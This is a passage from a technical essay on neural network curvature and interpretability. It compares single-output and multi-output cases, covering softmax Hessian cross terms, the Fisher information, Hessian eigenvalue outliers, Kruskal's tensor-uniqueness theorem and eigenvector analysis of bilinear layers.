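Hebbar's repair is to treat the probabilities as the network's behaviour, which removes the cross terms from the loss. When the predictions match the targets, the second derivative of the loss with respect to each probability is 1/pₖ, or about 1.4, 5 and 10 in the example. But the gradients now include the softmax. Raising θ₁ changes the three probabilities at rates of 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07, and raising θ₂ changes them at −0.14, 0.16 and −0.02. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and weighting each product by 1/pₖ gives −0.042, −0.112 and 0.014, which add up to −0.14.

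So the Hessian is the same as before. The repair only moves the coupling from the loss into the Jacobian.

Treating the probabilities as the outputs does restore the result about rank. A feature that raises all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it disappears from the Jacobian as well as the Hessian, and the two matrices have the same rank again. Becker-Kahn's count then needs a small correction, because the probabilities for each input add up to 1. At most K − 1 of their gradients can be independent, so the Jacobian cannot have the full rank of K·D. Leaving out one probability per input gives a count of N − (K − 1)·D. The MNIST network would have to satisfy 540,000 conditions instead of 600,000, still far more than it has parameters.

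Statisticians know this matrix as the Fisher information:

F = Σₓ Σₖ pₖ(x) ∇log pₖ(x) ∇log pₖ(x)ᵀ

The Fisher information measures how easily one could detect a small change in the parameters from samples of the network's predictions. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) derives it for both losses. Squared error corresponds to a normal distribution with a variance of 1 around the output, so M is the identity. With a single output, the Fisher information then reduces to the sum of gradient products in the scalar derivation. Softmax gives JᵀMJ with the cross terms. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) states that the Fisher information equals the Gauss-Newton term if the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family, as logits are. This class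 of distributions includes both cases here.

This common formula is the best argument that the mathematics stays the same. In both cases the Hessian at a perfect fit measures how sensitive the predicted distribution is to the parameters. But deriving the formula for a scalar output with squared error, then adding up the results over the logits, gives the wrong matrix for a classifier.

### Labels that no finite network can match

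So far the predictions have matched the targets, but a classifier trained on labels cannot achieve this with finite logits. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) exactly solved an example that shows what happens instead.

Their model has two classes and no hidden layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of d input values, so the model has 2d parameters. In the simplest version, all inputs in a class are identical, and the input vectors of the two classes are orthogonal. During training, the gap between the logits on each input grows like the logarithm of the training time t, and the Hessian shrinks like 1/t. Training ten times as long therefore makes the basin about three times as wide, although the model still relies on the same two features of its input. The loss has no finite minimum, so the width depends on when training stops and can't measure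 the features alone.

The same example confirms the corrected count of flat directions. It has two inputs with two logits each, so stacking the logits would leave 2d − 4 flat directions. Gur-Ari and colleagues found 2d − 2, because the softmax output doesn't change when both logits on an input shift by the same amount.

The error term is absent here because the logits are linear in the parameters, but it generally remains in a deeper network. In his comments, Hebbar thought that solutions at infinity would not much change the count of dimensions, since one could count the directions in which the parameters diverge instead of the points where they end up. That may preserve the count, but the basin still has no definite width.

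Next-token prediction is different because the same text can continue in several ways. Suppose a context occurs ten times in the training data, and one token follows it seven times, another twice and a third once. The best prediction is then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which finite logits can produce (apart from the tokens that never follow, whose probability can only approach zero). The average loss is about 0.80 instead of zero. The individual errors stay nonzero but cancel over the ten occurrences, and so the error term for this context cancels too. For the first token, seven errors of −0.3 and three of 0.7 add up to zero.

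*What's in a Tree?* (2026), which uses simple statistical models as stand-ins for language, states the general condition for a model's cross-entropy Hessian to equal the Gauss-Newton term exactly. The model must be able to represent the true next-token distribution, and it must have reached the optimum for that whole distribution, not just for a finite sample. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes this relation as a limit, in which the Fisher information approaches the Hessian as the model approaches the true distribution.

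Real language models fall short of this in two ways. Most long contexts occur only once in the training data, so their targets are ordinary labels. The models also do not sit at a minimum. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues for an OpenAI open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, on 64-token passages from Wikipedia, and reports extremely large negative eigenvalues. These must come from the error term, because the Gauss-Newton term has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is cross-entropy. The estimate is rough, since it uses only ten steps of an approximate method and the model's training data are unknown. But if it is even roughly right, the Fisher information alone describes this model's curvature on that text poorly.

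### Whether Becker-Kahn should have conceded

How much Becker-Kahn's concession about the loss matters depends on the claim. The cross terms make little difference to the number of flat directions. As long as all probabilities are above zero, M maps only a common shift of the logits to zero, so any parameter change that affects the logits in another way still has curvature. An essay about the number of features could cover the cross terms in a footnote.

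McDougall and colleagues also made claims about the size of features and whether features are orthogonal, and he conceded too much about both. Both properties depend on M, as the cosine of −0.76 in the example shows.

Bushnaq's later work includes the missing terms. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) wrote the Hessian with a double sum over pairs of outputs, then chose squared error, which removes the cross terms. They used squared error to define a behavioural loss, separate from the training loss, that measures how far the network's outputs move from their original values when its parameters change. Any network fits its own outputs perfectly, so its current parameters are always a minimum of this loss, even if training has not finished.

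Bushnaq and colleagues called their choice of squared error arbitrary and suggested in a footnote that KL divergence might suit language models better. KL divergence is the extra cross-entropy from predicting with one distribution when another is correct. Here the targets are the network's own probabilities, which always lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the difficulty with labels disappears. The error term is zero, and the behavioural Hessian is exactly the Fisher information. The cross terms remain because M is unchanged.

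Researchers still tend to use the simpler version. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues, including Bushnaq (2026), used squared error "for notational simplicity" and noted that the setup generalizes to other losses. They counted how many leading eigenvectors of the behavioural Hessian are needed to recover a trained network's performance. In one experiment, they trained student networks of various widths to imitate a fixed teacher. Each added neuron brought 21 parameters, but it required 10.8 more eigenvectors while the student was narrower than the teacher and only 1.7 more beyond the teacher's width. On MNIST, the number of eigenvectors needed continued to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

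The definition generalizes to many outputs, but the number of leading directions might change. For a classifier, adding the same constant to every logit counts as a change in behaviour under squared error between logits, but not under KL divergence. The two measures also rank the remaining directions differently, so a network may need more leading directions under one than under the other.

### Large eigenvalues and the number of classes

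The formula suggests that the number of outputs should be visible in the Hessians of trained classifiers, and researchers have reported this since 2017. Most of the eigenvalues form a dense bulk near zero, and a few large outliers lie apart from it. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, trained a network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 neurons on data drawn from k clusters, with one class and one output per cluster. The number of outliers equaled the number of classes for k = 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50.

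Their derivation, however, treats the network's output as a single real number. For classification, they use the probability of the correct class, much as TRAK later used the margin. They expected about k outliers because inputs in the same cluster resemble each other and so contribute similar gradients. If so, the outliers reflect the clusters in the data, and not necessarily the outputs. Clusters, classes and outputs increased together in the experiment, so the outliers could come from either the clusters or the outputs. Separating the two effects would require changing the number of outputs while keeping the data fixed, or the reverse.

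Papyan's *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) also reports about as many outliers as classes in larger networks, including an 18-layer image classifier. In *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019), he traced the outliers to a pattern in the derivatives of the logits and approximated the corresponding directions by averaging these derivatives instead of computing eigenvectors. In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), he reviewed earlier measurements and reported only that the number of outliers "often" equals the number of classes.

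Gur-Ari and colleagues asked whether training stays within these few directions. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Soon after training began, almost all of the loss gradient lay in the space of the top ten eigenvectors. After about 100 steps, that space also changed little, while the space of the next ten kept drifting. When they varied the number of eigenvectors, the space was stable with up to nine and became less stable from ten onward. They noted that the dimension of the stable space might be better described as one less than the number of classes, which is also the number of independent differences between ten logits.

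But the gradient can also concentrate in a network with one output. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient and the Hessian times the gradient, which is high when the gradient lies along the directions of largest curvature. It averaged 0.96 for a simple softmax classifier on MNIST and 0.99 for a network that fitted a noisy sine wave, a task with one output. Even with random labels, it was 0.86.

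Newer measurements support the figure of nine in some networks but not others. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, pointed out that the top eigenvectors seem stable whenever the training steps are small, because the parameters have hardly moved. They therefore divided the change in the space these eigenvectors span by the distance the parameters had moved. They compared the top 5, 9, 10, 15 and 20 eigenvectors in a two-layer network on MNIST and a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and only the space of the top nine was consistently stable. In a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalization, a method of rescaling activations during training, the top space did not stabilize.

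Liao and Kyrillidis explain the nine directions using the class labels. They average the loss gradient over each class, subtract the overall average, and find that the ten vectors span nearly the same space as the top nine eigenvectors. The ten vectors, weighted by class size, add up to zero, so at most nine can be independent. The softmax also removes one direction, because adding the same amount to every output does not change its result. Either fact is enough to explain the number nine, so finding nine directions is not evidence for the cross terms.

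*Hessian Surgery* (2026) shows how uncertain such counts can be. In a 50-layer classifier with ten classes, the eight largest eigenvalues ranged from 828.6 down to 20.5, and the ninth was close to zero. The paper treats this as consistent with Papyan's prediction of nine large outliers and a smaller tenth, although it found only eight large ones. The ninth may be missing because the eigenvalues came from a single short run of an approximate method.

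### How more outputs weaken the overlap

Other research looks at the entries of the Hessian instead of its eigenvalues. Grouping the parameters by neuron divides the Hessian into blocks, and the off-diagonal blocks contain the second derivatives with respect to parameters of two different neurons. These blocks are often small in both trained and untrained networks. In 2004, Collobert attributed this to cross-entropy after studying a binary classifier with one output. He found the pattern with cross-entropy but not with squared error, and noted that only cross-entropy produces a factor of p(1 − p), which tends to zero as the network becomes confident.

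Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rejected this explanation in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*. The factor p(1 − p) also appears in the diagonal blocks, so it cannot explain why the off-diagonal blocks are smaller. They argued that the number of classes is a major cause of the pattern, and that Collobert missed it under squared error because he had only two classes. A result from a single-output network had therefore led to a mistaken general conclusion that lasted about twenty years.

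They first considered a model without hidden layers. Under squared error, the blocks between different classes are exactly zero. Under cross-entropy, the block for classes i and j has the weight −pᵢpⱼ, and the diagonal block for class i has the weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Before training, each of the K classes has a probability of about 1/K, so the first weight is about 1/(K − 1) the size of the second. That is 0.11 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred. Simulations with 1,000 random draws for each number of classes agreed with the predicted rate.

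For a network with one hidden layer, the number of outputs matters even under squared error. The block that links hidden neurons i and j is proportional to the sum over all outputs of vᵢvⱼ, where vᵢ and vⱼ are the two neurons' weights into that output. The block for neuron i alone is proportional to the sum of vᵢ². With one output, vᵢvⱼ is typically about as large as vᵢ². With many outputs and random weights, the products vᵢvⱼ have mixed signs and largely cancel, while the squares add up. Dong and colleagues proved that, for both losses, the ratio of the first block's size to the second's falls like 1/√K, where K is the number of outputs. This is roughly 0.1 for 100 outputs and 0.002 for 200,000.

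This second effect of having many outputs does not depend on cross terms. The stacked formula is correct under squared error, but it typically gives different results than it does for a single output. Two hidden neurons that respond to the same inputs overlap heavily if they feed one output, but are nearly orthogonal if they feed thousands of outputs with unrelated weights. So a scalar toy model exaggerates how much hidden features overlap, at least at the start of training.

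The theorems cover only random initial weights and normally distributed inputs, with the number of inputs and their dimension growing together. The experiments go somewhat further. In a network with eight hidden neurons and 100 outputs, one for each class in CIFAR-100, the off-diagonal blocks were already small before training under both losses. On artificial data with 500 classes, the pattern within each layer persisted until training converged. Dong and colleagues do not claim that a large number of classes is the only possible cause.

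The cross terms of softmax still matter in a language model, even though each one is small. Each row of M sums to zero, so the off-diagonal entries together always match the diagonal entry in magnitude. With 100 equally probable classes, the diagonal entry is 0.0099 and each of the 99 others is −0.0001. Because the rows sum to zero, there is no curvature along a common shift of all the logits, however many there are.

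After training, the probabilities are far from equal. If a language model gives two tokens a probability of nearly 0.5 each, their logits have a cosine close to −1 on that input, even with 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Over a whole dataset, the overlap depends on how often the same two tokens are both likely. Words that are frequent alternatives to each other should stay coupled, while most pairs will hardly interact.

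### Facts about networks and facts about smooth functions

Becker-Kahn's wider criticism in his September note is that none of the calculations uses a significant fact about neural networks, and this applies to his own formula as much as to the scalar one. The function f could be almost any smooth function, and the methods are a few lines of calculus and linear algebra. He therefore expected the conclusions to be fairly simple facts about smooth functions in general. Such facts can be useful steps in a larger argument, but he thought a significant result would have to draw on something specific, such as random initialization, gradient descent, the arrangement of layers or the activation function. He added that he had no such result himself.

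The theorems of Dong and colleagues illustrate what he was asking for. They assume random initial weights and a layer of ReLU neurons, and reach a conclusion about the number of outputs that does not follow from the chain rule alone. Most of what the chain rule leaves open is in the Jacobian, J. For softmax, M follows directly from the predictions, but J depends on what the network has learned. *What's in a Tree?* describes the learned Jacobian as the unresolved obstacle to deriving a transformer's curvature from first principles, because training can rotate and mix the features or add unrelated directions of high curvature.

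Hebbar answered the note much later. He agreed that the written part of his essay used only trivial facts about networks, and explained that it was groundwork for a claim he made in the accompanying video, about how ReLU networks lose information. He also agreed that the theorem applies only when there are more parameters than conditions, and that he should have said so at the outset. By then he no longer believed that the precise form of his claim was relevant to practical networks. An approximate version might be salvageable, but he doubted its value and thought the essay as a whole had not held up well.

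## Decomposing the network itself: one output gives a matrix, many give a tensor

The Hessian of the loss is a matrix however many outputs the network has, contrary to Bushnaq's expectation of tensors. A tensor appears only partway through the calculation, where the second derivatives of K outputs with respect to N parameters form a K × N × N array. The chain rule then sums the array's slices into a matrix.

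He was right about a different object, the function from the network's inputs to its outputs. The Hessian describes how the loss depends on the parameters. Splitting the input-output function of the simplest nonlinear networks into simple parts involves a matrix when there is one output and a tensor with three indices when there are several. This changes the mathematics, because the main theorem about symmetric matrices has no equally convenient counterpart for tensors.

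### Neurons that square their inputs

Take a network with one hidden layer, in which neuron n squares a weighted sum of the inputs. With wₙ for its list of input weights and vₙ for its weight into the output, the network computes

f(x) = Σₙ vₙ (wₙ·x)² = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₙ vₙ wₙwₙᵀ

Q is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per input, and each entry is how strongly a pair of inputs interacts. It equals half the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, so it is easy to confuse with the Hessian of the loss.

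By the spectral theorem, every real symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors uᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ. The output therefore splits into separate squares:

f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ (uᵢ·x)²

There are at most as many squares as inputs, and a computer finds them quickly. Keeping only the m eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the best approximation of Q with m squares.

The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues belongs to this family, with every vₙ equal to 1 and a bias added. Its target also has the form xᵀAx, with A diagonal, so each feature is one input. They note in a footnote that assuming a diagonal A loses little generality, because any other symmetric A becomes diagonal if one measures the inputs along its eigenvectors. Their features are thus the principal axes of the target. This justification depends on having one output, because a target with several outputs has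 several matrices, and in general no single change of coordinates makes them all diagonal while keeping the axes perpendicular.

With K outputs, each output k has its own weights vₖₙ and its own matrix Qₖ. Stacking these matrices gives a third-order tensor, a table with three indices:

Tₖᵢⱼ = Σₙ vₖₙ wₙᵢ wₙⱼ

Each Qₖ still has perpendicular eigenvectors, but two symmetric matrices share a complete set of them only if Q₁Q₂ = Q₂Q₁. This holds when the neurons' input weight vectors are all perpendicular to each other and usually fails otherwise. They cannot all be perpendicular in a layer with more neurons than inputs.

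Treating the choice of output as an input does not help here, although it did for the loss. The sum Σₖ uₖfₖ(x) is a scalar function of x and a list of output weights u, but each of its terms multiplies three numbers, uₖ, xᵢ and xⱼ. The function is therefore cubic instead of quadratic, and its coefficients are the entries of the same tensor.

### What a second output adds

Suppose a network with two inputs and two squaring neurons returns x₁² + x₂². The obvious guess is that one neuron computes x₁² and the other x₂². But

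x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

so the neurons could just as well respond to the sum and the difference of the inputs. Rotating the weights by any other angle works too, since the output is the squared distance from the origin, which does not depend on the choice of axes. Q is the identity matrix here. Its eigenvalues are equal, so every direction is an eigenvector and the spectral theorem does not single out a pair.

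A second output can settle the matter in either direction:

| Second output | With neurons x₁² and x₂² | With neurons (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² |
|---|---|---|
| x₁² − x₂² | output weights 1 and −1 | impossible |
| 2x₁x₂ | impossible | output weights ½ and −½ |

The entry in the first row is impossible because any mixture of (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² contains x₁² and x₂² in equal amounts. In the second row, no mixture of x₁² and x₂² contains the product x₁x₂. Knowing the first output exactly on every input would not help decide between the two rows.

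A network that returns all three functions needs three neurons, because the three matrices are linearly independent and each neuron contributes only one matrix wₙwₙᵀ. Any three squares whose weights point along three different lines are enough, such as x₁², x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)², or x₁², x₂² and (x₁ − x₂)². Adding more outputs doesn't narrow the choice, because any such set can produce every quadratic function of two inputs. More outputs help to identify the neurons only if there are not too many neurons for the number of inputs.

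The model of Scherlis and colleagues has the same freedom. They note that rotating the whole set of feature vectors in the space of neurons does not change the capacities, the fractions of a dimension devoted to each feature. With three neurons, as in one of their test cases, the rotation has three independent angles. Every rotation gives the same output and loss, so these do not determine whether a particular neuron responds to one feature or to several. Scherlis and colleagues treat rotated weights as a separate cause of mixed neurons and leave it out of their study. Their results about how features share the available dimensions therefore still hold, but a researcher who wants to know what each neuron does would need more than this model's one output.

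Rotations also matter for the basins of the earlier sections. A rotation that changes no output on any input is a flat direction of the loss, whatever the training data. Another flat direction comes from each neuron separately, because doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four changes nothing. For networks with learned output weights and typical parameter settings, the counts are:

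| Inputs | Neurons | Outputs | Parameters | Flat directions from rescaling | Other flat directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 3 |

These numbers assume enough training inputs to determine the functions completely. The second output adds two parameters but reduces the number of flat directions by one.

### When the neurons can be recovered

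The spectral theorem always gives perpendicular directions, so they cannot match the neurons' input weights when those weights are not perpendicular. Suppose the neurons compute x₁² and (x₁ + x₂)², and the first output is their sum. Then Q₁ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its eigenvectors are (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85). Neither eigenvector matches the input weights (1, 0) or (1, 1).

Now let a second output be x₁² − (x₁ + x₂)². Its matrix Q₂ has the rows (0, −1) and (−1, −1). The product Q₂Q₁⁻¹ has the rows (1, −2) and (0, −1), and its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the input weights of the two neurons. The eigenvalues, 1 and −1, are the ratios of each neuron's weight into the second output to its weight into the first. The method works if there are as many neurons as inputs, the neurons' input weights are linearly independent, Q₁ is invertible, and no two neurons have the same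 ratio.

Joseph Kruskal proved a much more general result in 1977. A tensor is rank-one if it is the product of three vectors. Each neuron contributes one such term, built from its output weights and two copies of its input weights. Rhodes (2009) emphasizes in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* that a matrix of rank two or more can always be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in many ways, while a tensor often has only one decomposition into rank-one tensors.

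Kruskal's condition uses a stricter notion of rank. The Kruskal rank of a list of vectors is the largest number k such that every choice of k vectors from the list is linearly independent. If a tensor is a sum of r rank-one terms, and the three lists of vectors in those terms have Kruskal ranks k₁, k₂ and k₃, then the decomposition is unique whenever

k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2r + 2

Here, "unique" means unique up to the order of the terms and the scaling of vectors within a term. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) gives a newer, more geometric proof. In the two-input example, two neurons with one output give a sum of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, but the condition requires 6. A suitable second output raises the sum to 6. Three neurons with three outputs give 7, but the condition requires 8. The condition agrees with the direct calculation in all three cases,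 although Rhodes notes that in general it is sufficient but not necessary.

For ten inputs and typical weights, a layer of two or more squaring neurons doesn't meet Kruskal's condition if it has only one output. With two outputs, layers of up to ten neurons meet it. The limit rises to 14 neurons with ten outputs and 18 neurons with 18 outputs, and more outputs don't raise it further.

Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, extended this reasoning to neurons that raise a weighted sum to any fixed power p. For d inputs, r neurons and K outputs, with at least two inputs and two neurons, almost every choice of weights is unique up to reordering and rescaling if

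p ≥ (2r − min(K, r)) / (min(r, d) − 1)

With ten inputs and ten neurons, the right-hand side is 19/9, or about 2.1, for one output, so this bound requires cubing. For two outputs it is exactly 2, so squaring is enough.

Using cubes instead of squares removes the ambiguity, because the coefficients then form a third-order tensor even with a single output. If the neurons compute x₁³ and x₂³, the output is x₁³ + x₂³. Rotating the weights by 45 degrees changes it to (x₁³ + 3x₁x₂²)/√2, a different function. One output therefore gives a matrix only in quadratic networks. The third index can come from a higher power as well as from a second output.

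The number of final outputs also matters less in deep networks than the two-layer case suggests. Usevich and colleagues proved that a deep network has only finitely many essentially different sets of weights if each pair of successive layers meets such a two-layer condition. Each hidden layer serves as the outputs of the layer before it, so having a single final output affects only the condition on the last hidden layer. If the layers never widen and there are at least two final outputs, squares are enough in every hidden layer. With one final output, their theorem requires cubes in the last hidden layer but still allows squares in the others.

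The theorem does not guarantee a unique set of weights, and a deep network can have more than one even when each pair of successive layers, taken alone, has only one. Usevich and colleagues give an example with two hidden layers and the outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². One network computes x₁² and x₂², then squares their sum and their difference. Another computes (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², combines them into x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, squares both, and subtracts the second square from the first to get the second output. Both networks have the same two outputs but different neurons, so even two outputs are not enough to identify the neurons in this example.

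Finding a unique decomposition is a separate problem. In *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, Hillar and Lim (2009) proved that several problems that are easy for matrices are NP-hard for third-order tensors: computing the rank, finding the best rank-one approximation, and deciding whether a given number is an eigenvalue. A fast method that solved any of these problems in every case would make it possible to solve every problem in the class NP quickly, which most computer scientists think impossible. The eigenvalue and rank-one problems remain hard when the tensor is symmetric in all three indices. For the symmetric version of rank, Hillar and Lim only conjectured hardness.

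These results describe the worst case. When the bound of Usevich and colleagues holds, standard tensor algorithms recover the weights of a two-layer network in polynomial time, and the two-output example needed only one matrix inverse and one set of eigenvectors. But someone studying a trained network often wants its few most important parts rather than an exact list of all of them. The largest eigenvalues provide the best such summary of a matrix, while no efficient method is guaranteed to find even the best single term for a tensor.

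### Bilinear layers in trained networks

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) applied this algebra to image classifiers and language models. Each neuron in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. The layer is a simplified version of the gated linear unit, which is common in language models and passes one of the sums through an activation function before multiplying. In small language models trained on the same amount of data, bilinear layers reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, a popular gated linear unit. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

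A product of two sums is a difference of two squares. For example,

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

So each output of a bilinear layer also has a symmetric matrix Qₖ, which Pearce and colleagues call an interaction matrix. To avoid decomposing the whole tensor, they choose an output direction, which assigns a weight uₖ to each output, and take the weighted sum of the interaction matrices. The sum is a single symmetric matrix, so the spectral theorem applies to it exactly. In a digit classifier, the direction for the digit 5 consists of the final-layer weights that produce the logit for 5.

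Pearce and colleagues computed the eigenvectors for MNIST from the network's weights alone. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were of noticeable size. The two leading positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 detect its horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detect its bottom part. Negative eigenvectors detect evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

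Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer. A classifier had to return "true" for images that resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative, and "false" otherwise. With two classes, the difference between the logits contains everything relevant, as in ARC's smallest network. The interaction matrix for this difference had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the similarity to the target image. The target and its negative match the eigenvector with opposite signs, but both give a large positive value because the similarity is squared. Pearce and colleagues had to train their own bilinear network because the method does not work on the original puzzle's architecture.

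For language models, Pearce and colleagues took output directions from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features. In a model with 33 million parameters, one feature activates after negations such as "not" and raises the probability of words like "good". Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66. The two corresponding eigenvectors together predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. They say they cherry-picked this circuit.

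A broader test covered three models with up to 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector predicted its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and using two eigenvectors raised the correlation above 0.75 for most features. These correlations depend strongly on the autoencoder. In a series of autoencoders for one layer, sixteen times as much training raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The language model was the same throughout, so whether its computation looks simple depends partly on which output directions a researcher uses.

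The eigenvectors also don't have to correspond to anything the network represents separately. They are perpendicular because of the theorem, as (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85) were in the example with neurons at an angle. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that an eigenvector may mix several features and expect the problem to be worse when many eigenvalues are large.

### Several outputs at once

The eigenvectors for one digit are perpendicular to each other but overlap with those for other digits, so adding an eigenvector for 3 to an image can also activate eigenvectors for other digits. This was a problem when Pearce and colleagues constructed patterns that make a classifier mistake other digits for a 3. They therefore used a pseudoinverse, a generalized matrix inverse, to find a pattern that activates one of a set of leading eigenvectors and leaves the rest at zero. The patterns reduced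 accuracy much more than randomly shuffled versions did.

One can also write the complete tensor exactly as a sum over the eigenvectors of all ten digits. But with 512 eigenvectors per digit, the sum has 5,120 terms, and similar terms for different digits remain separate.

When no output directions are available beforehand, Pearce and colleagues flatten the tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. A singular value decomposition then gives perpendicular output directions in order of importance, each with its own interaction matrix. In the digit classifier, the most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from digits with a horizontal one, mainly 5. The next direction split digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Pearce and colleagues did not find these directions much more interpretable than analyzing each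 digit separately, but they expected the method to become more useful, and to take more computation, with more classes.

Flattening the tensor into a matrix lets a matrix theorem apply again, but loses the information that made the neurons identifiable. For example, the earlier outputs x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂² flatten to the rows (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, −1), which are perpendicular and equally long. The two singular values are therefore equal, so the matrix decomposition could return any rotated pair of output directions. Decomposing the tensor directly allows only the neurons x₁² and x₂².

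Kruskal's theorem would not guarantee a unique decomposition for the small language model, in which each layer has 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden neurons and 512 outputs. If those neurons squared their inputs, the three Kruskal ranks could add up to at most 1,536, and the theorem requires at least 4,098. The decomposition may still be unique. Usevich and colleagues cite stronger results that allow roughly d²/2 squaring neurons for d inputs, but only in networks whose layers widen towards the output, and the language model's layers narrow again after the hidden neurons. Pearce and colleagues suggest instead looking for a sparse set of features in the tensor, without requiring them to be perpendicular.

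Later work on bilinear layers often still starts with one output at a time. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) derives a separate set of eigenvectors for each logit, and *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) writes a separate quadratic function for each output neuron.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) treats a whole transformer, the usual architecture of language models, as one polynomial. It combines bilinear layers with a bilinear form of attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a text. One such attention layer is a polynomial of degree five in its inputs. A full tensor with n indices of size d has dⁿ entries, but the paper's compressed form needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of n. Stacking layers multiplies their degrees, so two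 bilinear layers in a row already make a polynomial of degree four. Deeper networks therefore need a tensor with many indices even for a single output, such as one logit.

The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) ranks interpretability as the second least developed use of tensors in language models, after tokenization, and counts three substantive works on it. One of them, TensorLens, represents a complete transformer as a fourth-order tensor, with position and dimension indices for both the input and the output. This tensor depends on the input, unlike the tensor of a bilinear layer, so it describes what the model does to one text and must be recomputed for each new text.

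### ReLU and gated layers

Most networks do not consist of squares and products, and the example comes out differently for ReLU. The function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ or x₂ is zero. If the two neurons responded to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ instead, the kinks would lie along the diagonals, so one output is enough to tell the two cases apart. Usevich and colleagues cite a proof that deep ReLU networks are identifiable for typical weights if the number of neurons never increases from one layer to the next. The rotation freedom of the quadratic model therefore does not extend to all networks with one output.

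ReLU layers, however, do not have a single interaction matrix. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* describes how they divide the input space into regions and compute a linear function plus a constant in each. Within one region, the slopes of one output form a vector and those of K outputs form a matrix. The singular value decomposition can be applied to that matrix without tensors, but the result holds only within that region.

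Researchers can apply quadratic methods to ordinary layers by changing the network or approximating it. Pearce and colleagues changed TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and SwiGLU layers. The gate in such a layer computes t·sigmoid(βt), which becomes t/2 when β is zero, so the layer becomes bilinear. They lowered β to zero gradually over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than in a control run that kept its gates.

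*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) calls a bilinear base model "an unconventional design choice" and so takes the other approach, converting trained layers with ordinary or gated activations into polynomials. A quadratic approximation has one interaction matrix per output, so we must again choose between decomposing one matrix and decomposing a tensor. The approximation can also reintroduce the rotation problem. For independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, the best quadratic approximation of ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) has a quadratic part proportional to x₁² + x₂². Rotating both neurons by the same angle leaves that part unchanged, although it moves the kinks in the original function.

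## Superposition with one output and with many

The quadratic model's single output determines how features share the available dimensions, though not what each neuron does. Scherlis and colleagues worked out these shares exactly for one output. If each feature has its own output, the result changes, and whether features share neurons at all depends on the loss and on whether a nonlinearity follows the final weights.

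### The loss of the quadratic model

As before, the target is y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², with importances vᵢ. For N features and D neurons, where D is less than N, the network returns

ỹ = Σₐ (Wₐ·x)² + b

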